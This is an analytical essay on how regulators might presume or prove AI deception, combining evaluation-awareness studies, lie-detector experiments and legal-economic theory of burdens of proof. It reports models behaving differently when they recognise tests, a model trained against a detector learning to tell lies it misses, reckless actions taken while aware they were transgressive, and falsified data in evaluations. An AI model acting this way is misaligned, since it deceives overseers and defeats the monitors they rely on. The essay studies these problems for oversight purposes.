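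Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) points out that recognising a test is different from acting on it, and cites a study that found expressed awareness had a limited effect. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an experiment in which researchers altered a model's activations to reduce its awareness, and its behaviour moved closer to what it would do in real use. The effect probably varies between models and tasks, so an evaluator cannot assume that noticing a test changed a model's behaviour.

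Uncertainty about whether a model believed a test was real weakens the evidence for both developers and their critics. A developer can say that a model that deceived someone in a test thought nobody was real, and a critic can say that a model that behaved well knew someone was watching.

Evaluators can reduce the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either Astra or Sol had expressed this awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious misconduct flags than Sol. Expressed awareness therefore does not explain the improvement, though unexpressed awareness might. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how easily models recognise particular tests, and a regulator could use it to reject the most obvious ones.

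### Training a model against its detector

If a detector works, a developer will be tempted to use it in training so that the model learns not to lie. Cundy and Gleave tested whether this makes a model honest or only better at avoiding the detector. They gave a model 2 points for a lie the detector missed, 1 point for the truth and −1 for a lie it caught. The 2 points represent a human reviewer's preference for a pleasing falsehood when nothing warns them that it is false.

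If the detector catches a share p of all lies, an average lie earns

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p points.

Lying earns more on average than the 1 point for honesty only if the chance of being caught is below one third. A detector that catches half of all lies should therefore be enough to make honesty score higher. But when the training method let the model try out its own answers, the model learned to tell the kind of lie the detector missed. It lied more than 85% of the time when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies.

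The model lied less under other conditions. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, it lied in about 8% of its answers. Training the model on answers written in advance, which gave it less chance to experiment, kept lying below 25% at realistic detection rates. Penalising the model for drifting too far from an honest earlier version also reduced lying. The experiments used one dataset and fairly small models, and Cundy and Gleave do not know whether the results would hold for much larger ones.

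If a developer used a detector in training, clean readings from that detector are therefore weak evidence that the model is honest. A regulator should ask whether the developer did this, and should have another detector that the developer has never trained against. Lowering the original detector's threshold may also help, because many of the lies that had escaped detection still scored well above honest answers, but it also produces more false alarms.

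### Proof, presumption or neither

| Evidence | What it can support now | What would change this |
|---|---|---|
| A high probe score | A closer look by a person | A blind test in which the probe catches most lies of a kind it was not trained on, with few false alarms |
| A written plan that the model carries out | A presumption of intent, and sometimes proof | Evidence that models often write such plans without being guided by them |
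| No plan in the reasoning | Some reassurance about tasks that need long reasoning | Proof that the model could not have done the task without writing out its reasoning |
| Good behaviour in tests | A comparison between versions of a model | The same behaviour after researchers suppress the model's awareness of the test |
| False statements followed by a cover-up | A presumption of intent | Reruns showing that the model does the same when it could not mislead anyone |

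A presumption therefore has to start from conduct or a written plan. Probes can help investigators decide where to look, but a probe score alone should not shift the burden to a developer. A low score or a clean test record also should not be enough to rebut a presumption based on what the model did.

In its assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes took reckless actions for a user, and that its internal activations indicated it was "aware that these actions are transgressive" at the time. Although Anthropic was describing its own tests, this makes an entirely innocent mistake less likely in AISI's exercise too. But it does not show whether the model thought the maintainer was real. To find out, researchers would need to build a probe for whether a model represents a person as real, show that it works on cases where they know the answer, and then run it on the record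 of the attack.

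## How base rates and the cost of errors decide when to presume

Suppose a detector, much better than any researchers have now, caught 90% of deceptive transcripts and wrongly flagged only 1% of honest ones. A regulator would still have to decide whether to presume deception whenever it flagged a transcript. The answer depends on how common deception is and which kind of mistake does more harm.

### How often a flag is right

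The base rate is the share of cases that are truly deceptive before anyone applies a test. This illustration uses 10,000 transcripts and two possible base rates:

| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive transcripts | 100 | 10 |
| Deceptive transcripts flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Honest transcripts | 9,900 | 9,990 |
| Honest transcripts flagged | 99 | About 100 |
| Flags that are right | 90 of 189 (48%) | 9 of about 109 (8%) |

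The detector is equally accurate in both columns. When deception is rarer, there are fewer deceptive transcripts to catch but almost as many honest ones to flag by mistake.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the counting. If D means that a transcript is deceptive, H that it is honest and F that the detector flags it, then

P(D | F) = P(F | D) × P(D) / [P(F | D) × P(D) + P(F | H) × P(H)]

With a 1% base rate, the probability that a flagged transcript is deceptive is (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99), or 48%. A flag is 90 times as likely on a deceptive transcript as on an honest one, so it multiplies the odds of deception by 90 whatever the base rate. If those odds were very low before the flag, they may still be low after it.

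Courts face the same problem. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, imagines a court that hears cases about 20 harmful acts and 100 harmless ones. A piece of evidence appears in 10% of the harmful cases and 5% of the harmless ones, or two harmful cases and five harmless ones. The evidence is twice as likely to appear if the act was harmful, but an act with this evidence still has only a two in seven chance of being harmful, so the defendant should win under the preponderance standard.

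### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that a flagged transcript is deceptive. Let A be the cost of acting against a model that was honest, and M the cost of missing one that was deceptive. Acting on the flag costs (1 − p)A on average, and ignoring it costs pM. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)A, which means when

p > A / (A + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false accusation, a flag is worth acting on when its chance of being right is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. That is true at a base rate of 1%, where 48% of flags are right, but not at 0.1%, where only 8% are.

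The threshold for presuming deception depends on how harmful a missed deception is relative to a false accusation. If both harms double, the threshold doesn't change. Kaplow points out that high stakes make wrongful acquittals worse as well as wrongful convictions, so they don't by themselves justify the high standard of proof in criminal trials, though lawyers often cite them. The possibility of a catastrophe is therefore a reason to presume deception only if it increases the harm from a miss by a larger factor than the harm from a false accusation. With AI it often would, because delaying an honest model does about the same harm however dangerous a deceptive one would have been.

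The formula can also be used to work out how much worse than a miss a false finding must be to justify a given threshold. In a survey of American federal judges that Kaplow cites, the average judge equated proof beyond a reasonable doubt with a probability of about 90%, and clear and convincing evidence with about 75%. Those thresholds make sense if a false finding is nine times as bad as a miss in a criminal trial, and three times as bad where the clear and convincing standard applies. This supports the view that intent must be proved, at least when somebody could go to prison.

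A regulator can use several thresholds at once, because its possible responses have different costs. The costs below are invented, and only the ratio within each row matters.

| Response | Cost if the model was honest | Cost of failing to respond if it was deceptive | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Retrain the model | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Withdraw the model | 1 | 1 | 50% |

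An investigation takes some staff time and may prevent serious harm. Retraining takes more work and has less to offer, because it may only teach a deceptive model to hide better. Withdrawal takes a useful tool away from every customer. On these figures, a flag with an 8% chance of being right justifies only an investigation. A flag with a 48% chance also justifies retraining, but not quite withdrawal.

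### What a right of reply adds

Now suppose the developer can answer each flag, for example by showing that the model was playing a role, and that this clears 80% of the wrongly flagged cases and 20% of the rightly flagged ones. With a 1% base rate, about 20 honest and 72 deceptive cases remain, so 78% of the remaining flags are correct. With a 0.1% base rate, the share of correct flags rises from 8% to about 26%.

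When deception is rare, whether to retrain the model depends on the developer's reply. A flag alone falls below the 10% threshold for retraining, but a flag that the developer has failed to answer is well above it. When deception is more common, at a base rate of 1%, the reply makes no difference to retraining. Of the roughly 97 flagged cases that the developer answers successfully, 18 are deceptive, which is about 19% and still above the threshold. The reply does affect withdrawal at that base rate, because only an unanswered flag passes the 50% threshold.

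This assumes that the innocent find it easier to answer than the deceptive do. If 80% of the deceptive cases also escaped, the shares would fall to 48% and 8%. A rule that accepted the model's own statement that nothing was real would probably work this badly.

### Acting without believing

In 1983, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described the general form of a presumption. People who know one fact must "proceed as if" a second fact were true until they have sufficient reason to think otherwise (quoted in *Legal Argumentation, Constitutional Interpretation and Presumption of Constitutionality*, 2006). Matida's *El derecho como punto de partida del concepto filosófico de presunción* explains that Ullmann-Margalit started from law because she thought its language more precise than ordinary speech.

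You can act as if something were true without believing it. A woman who takes an umbrella when there is a 30% chance of rain thinks it probably won't rain, but getting wet would be worse than carrying the umbrella. Likewise, a regulator can retrain a model because there is a 26% chance of deception and still think the model probably wasn't deceptive.

This way of thinking about presumptions is older than Ullmann-Margalit. *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) quotes Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop, who held that a presumption determines who has to give reasons and denied that it means a "preponderance of probability". Godden and Walton think that presumptions can rest on epistemic, moral or procedural grounds, and that the evidence needed to rebut one depends on its grounds. For example, a developer could attack a presumption based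 on probability by showing that models like its own rarely deceive. The same evidence would be weaker against a presumption based on the harm that missed deception could do, though a low enough base rate would defeat that one too.

Engel (2021), in *Dr Livingstone, I Presume?*, objects that presuming is neither purely practical nor purely a matter of evidence. When the journalist Stanley greeted a stranger in an African village with those words, he had good reasons for his guess, but he was also asking a question and was ready to hear no. Engel therefore classes presumption as an attitude of inquiry. If we presume intent from a model's conduct, Engel's account fits better when the presumption mainly leads to an investigation than when it settles the matter.

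### Who can produce the evidence cheaply

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, ask which side should have to bring evidence if the aim is to keep the cost of the dispute low. They assume that both sides can obtain evidence that would settle the matter and already know what it shows. The side with the burden will then bring the evidence only if it helps, and the other side will bring nothing. If the accuser has the burden, somebody pays for evidence only when the accusation is true. If the accused has it, somebody pays only when the accusation is false. The accuser should therefore have the burden if

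P(true) × accuser's cost < P(false) × accused's cost

Suppose an outside group would have to spend $100,000 to show that a flagged model was deceptive, while its developer could spend $10,000 to rerun the model and show that it was honest.

| Chance that the flag is right | Average cost if the accuser has the burden | Average cost if the developer has it | Who should have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | About $47,600 | About $5,200 | The developer |
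| 8% | About $8,300 | About $9,200 | The accuser |

The accuser should have the burden of producing evidence when deception is rare enough, even if the developer's evidence is ten times cheaper, because otherwise most developers would be paying to disprove false alarms. Hay and Spier give a similar reason for the usual rule that plaintiffs bring the evidence. If 90% of people obey the law and a plaintiff's evidence costs 50% more than a defendant's, the burden should move to the defendant only when the facts already before the court are more than six times as likely after a breach as without one. A surgical instrument left inside a patient might be such a fact.

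They use the same two considerations, probability and how easily each side can get evidence, to explain existing presumptions. Courts presume that a posted letter arrived because it probably did. If goods are damaged while someone is looking after them for the owner, courts presume that person was careless, because he or she can find out what happened more easily than the owner can.

This is the best economic argument for making developers disclose what they know, but it concerns only who must bring evidence, which Hay and Spier treat separately from how sure the court must be. It therefore supports a presumption of Thayer's kind, which shifts the burden of production, but does not show that a developer should lose when the evidence is evenly balanced. It also depends on decisive evidence existing, and perhaps nobody has such evidence of what Mythos 5 believed about the maintainer.

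The cost of evidence can also change. *Presumption of Negligence* (Guerra, Luppi and Parisi 2024) argues that the choice of presumption should take account of who will invest in better evidence. A driver who has to disprove carelessness has a reason to buy a dashboard camera, and a developer in that position has a reason to keep full logs. But *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (Sanchirico 2008) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about behaviour. It finds that a party whose behaviour is in dispute has the strongest incentive to behave well when the other party bears the burden of proof. Hay and Spier mostly leave aside the burden's effect on behaviour, because in their model a party facing an efficient legal standard takes care whoever has the burden.

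### How a presumption changes behaviour

Bernardo, Talley and Welch (2000), in *A Theory of Legal Presumptions*, study how presumptions affect both lawsuits and the conduct that leads to them. A worker decides whether to make an effort, which the employer cannot observe. If the project goes badly, the employer may sue. In Bernardo and Talley (1999), in *A Note on Presumptions with Sequential Litigation*, a version of the same model in which the employer presents evidence first, the employer's chance of winning is

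E / (E + bW)

where E and W are the amounts of evidence that the employer and the worker bring, and b is the weight that the court gives the worker's evidence. If both bring the same amount, the employer wins half the time when b is 1, 20% of the time when b is 4, and 80% of the time when b is ¼. A presumption is simply a choice of b.

When damages are high enough to matter, the results are as follows:

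- **Strong presumption for the worker.** The employer never sues, so the worker never makes an effort.
- **Strong presumption for the employer.** The worker always makes an effort, but the employer sues after every bad result, including those that were just bad luck.
- **Moderate presumption.** The worker sometimes shirks and the employer sometimes sues.

When the presumption is moderate, shifting it in the worker's favour can lead to more lawsuits if effort affects results enough. The worker shirks more often, and the employer, knowing this, has more reason to sue after a failure. Bernardo and colleagues conclude that the best presumption may be strong or moderate, depending on how the cost of shirking compares with the cost of litigation.

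If the worker is a developer deciding how thoroughly to test an AI model, this is an argument for presuming against developers. It assumes that people who made an effort can defend themselves more easily than people who didn't. A developer that tested carefully can easily produce its test records, but it may be no better than a careless developer at proving what its model believed. The argument therefore supports a presumption that developers can rebut by showing what they did, as in Canada's due diligence defence, rather than by proving the model's state of mind.

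Kaplow adds that a lower standard of proof deters harmful conduct but also chills harmless conduct, a concern much like Justice Kagan's about lawful speech. Suppose a lower standard would stop ten releases of AI models that would each have done $5 million of net harm, but would also deter 20 useful releases worth $1 million each. Society would gain $50 million and lose $20 million, so the lower standard would be worth having. If it deterred 60 useful releases, it would do more harm than good. This calculation does not use the probability that a particular defendant is guilty.

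A stricter standard of proof can increase the number of honest models that courts wrongly condemn. Suppose developers release 100 honest models under a lax standard, and courts wrongly condemn 10% of them. If a stricter standard halves that rate to 5% but encourages developers to release 300 honest models, the number wrongly condemned rises from 10 to 15.

The same comparison applies to dropping the intent requirement, which also makes liability easier to establish. Dropping it is a good idea where this would discourage little of value, as with false statements about airfares, but a worse idea where developers would respond by making their models refuse to discuss politics.

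*Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (2007) is more favourable to the traditional preponderance rule, finding that it can give people efficient incentives to take care. Kaplow attributes such differences mainly to what economists include in their models, since earlier work usually left out the chilling of other, desirable behaviour. That omission matters for AI because a small company might abandon a useful product to avoid the risk of a lawsuit. But Kaplow accepts that the information needed to set the best standard is hard to obtain.

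Kaplow's argument also limits where the threshold formula applies. The formula takes the cases as given, so it suits decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a driver or approve a drug. Kaplow compares these decisions to medical treatment, where a doctor weighs the probability of a disease against the benefits and harms of treating it. Deciding whether to release a model is similar, which supports the view that developers should have to show that their models are safe. But the main purpose of a fine for past deception is to influence what other developers do, so a regulator setting one would also have to consider deterrence and chilling.

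### When the base rate is unknown

Nobody knows how often AI models deceive people in ordinary use, and the rate varies widely between models. In Apollo Research's test, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data 36% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0.17% of the time. If those were the base rates, a flag from the imaginary detector would be right about 98% of the time for Sol but only about 13% of the time for Astra. Even Astra's rate could be quite different in real work.

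Treating complete ignorance as a 50% chance can greatly overstate the probability of deception. A regulator who started at 50% would be 99% sure of deception after a single flag, although the true figure might be 8%. Legislatures can choose a starting point as a matter of policy, but a starting point chosen that way is not necessarily a good estimate. *Presumption of Patent Validity and Litigation Incentives* (2026), for example, models the legal presumption that a patent is valid as a shift in the court's initial belief.

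Fortunately, a regulator doesn't need to know the exact base rate. It needs to know only whether the rate is high enough to justify a particular response. With the same detector, thresholds and rebuttal rates as before, the lowest base rates that would justify each response are:

| Response | After a flag alone | After a flag and a failed rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | About 1 in 8,900 | About 1 in 35,600 |
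| Retrain the model | About 1 in 810 | About 1 in 3,240 |
| Withdraw the model | About 1 in 90 | About 1 in 360 |

Investigation is therefore easy to defend even when estimates of the base rate differ a hundredfold, while withdrawal requires much better information.

The number of flags gives some of that information. Suppose all 10,000 transcripts came from one model. If that model were honest, the detector would wrongly flag about 100 transcripts, and rarely more than 120. A count of 189 would therefore show that the model sometimes deceives people, even though about half of the individual flags are wrong. A count of 109 would not show this, because the detector could easily flag that many transcripts from an honest model by chance. This method requires an accurate estimate of the detector's error rate. If the detector flagged 2% of honest transcripts rather than 1%, an honest model would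 get about 200 flags.

A safer method is for people to closely examine a random sample of transcripts, including ones the detector did not flag. If they found no deception in 3,000 transcripts, they could be 95% confident that the base rate was below one in 1,000, which is too low for a flag alone to justify retraining. But the reviewers would have to recognise deception when they saw it, which is the difficulty Smith and colleagues describe.
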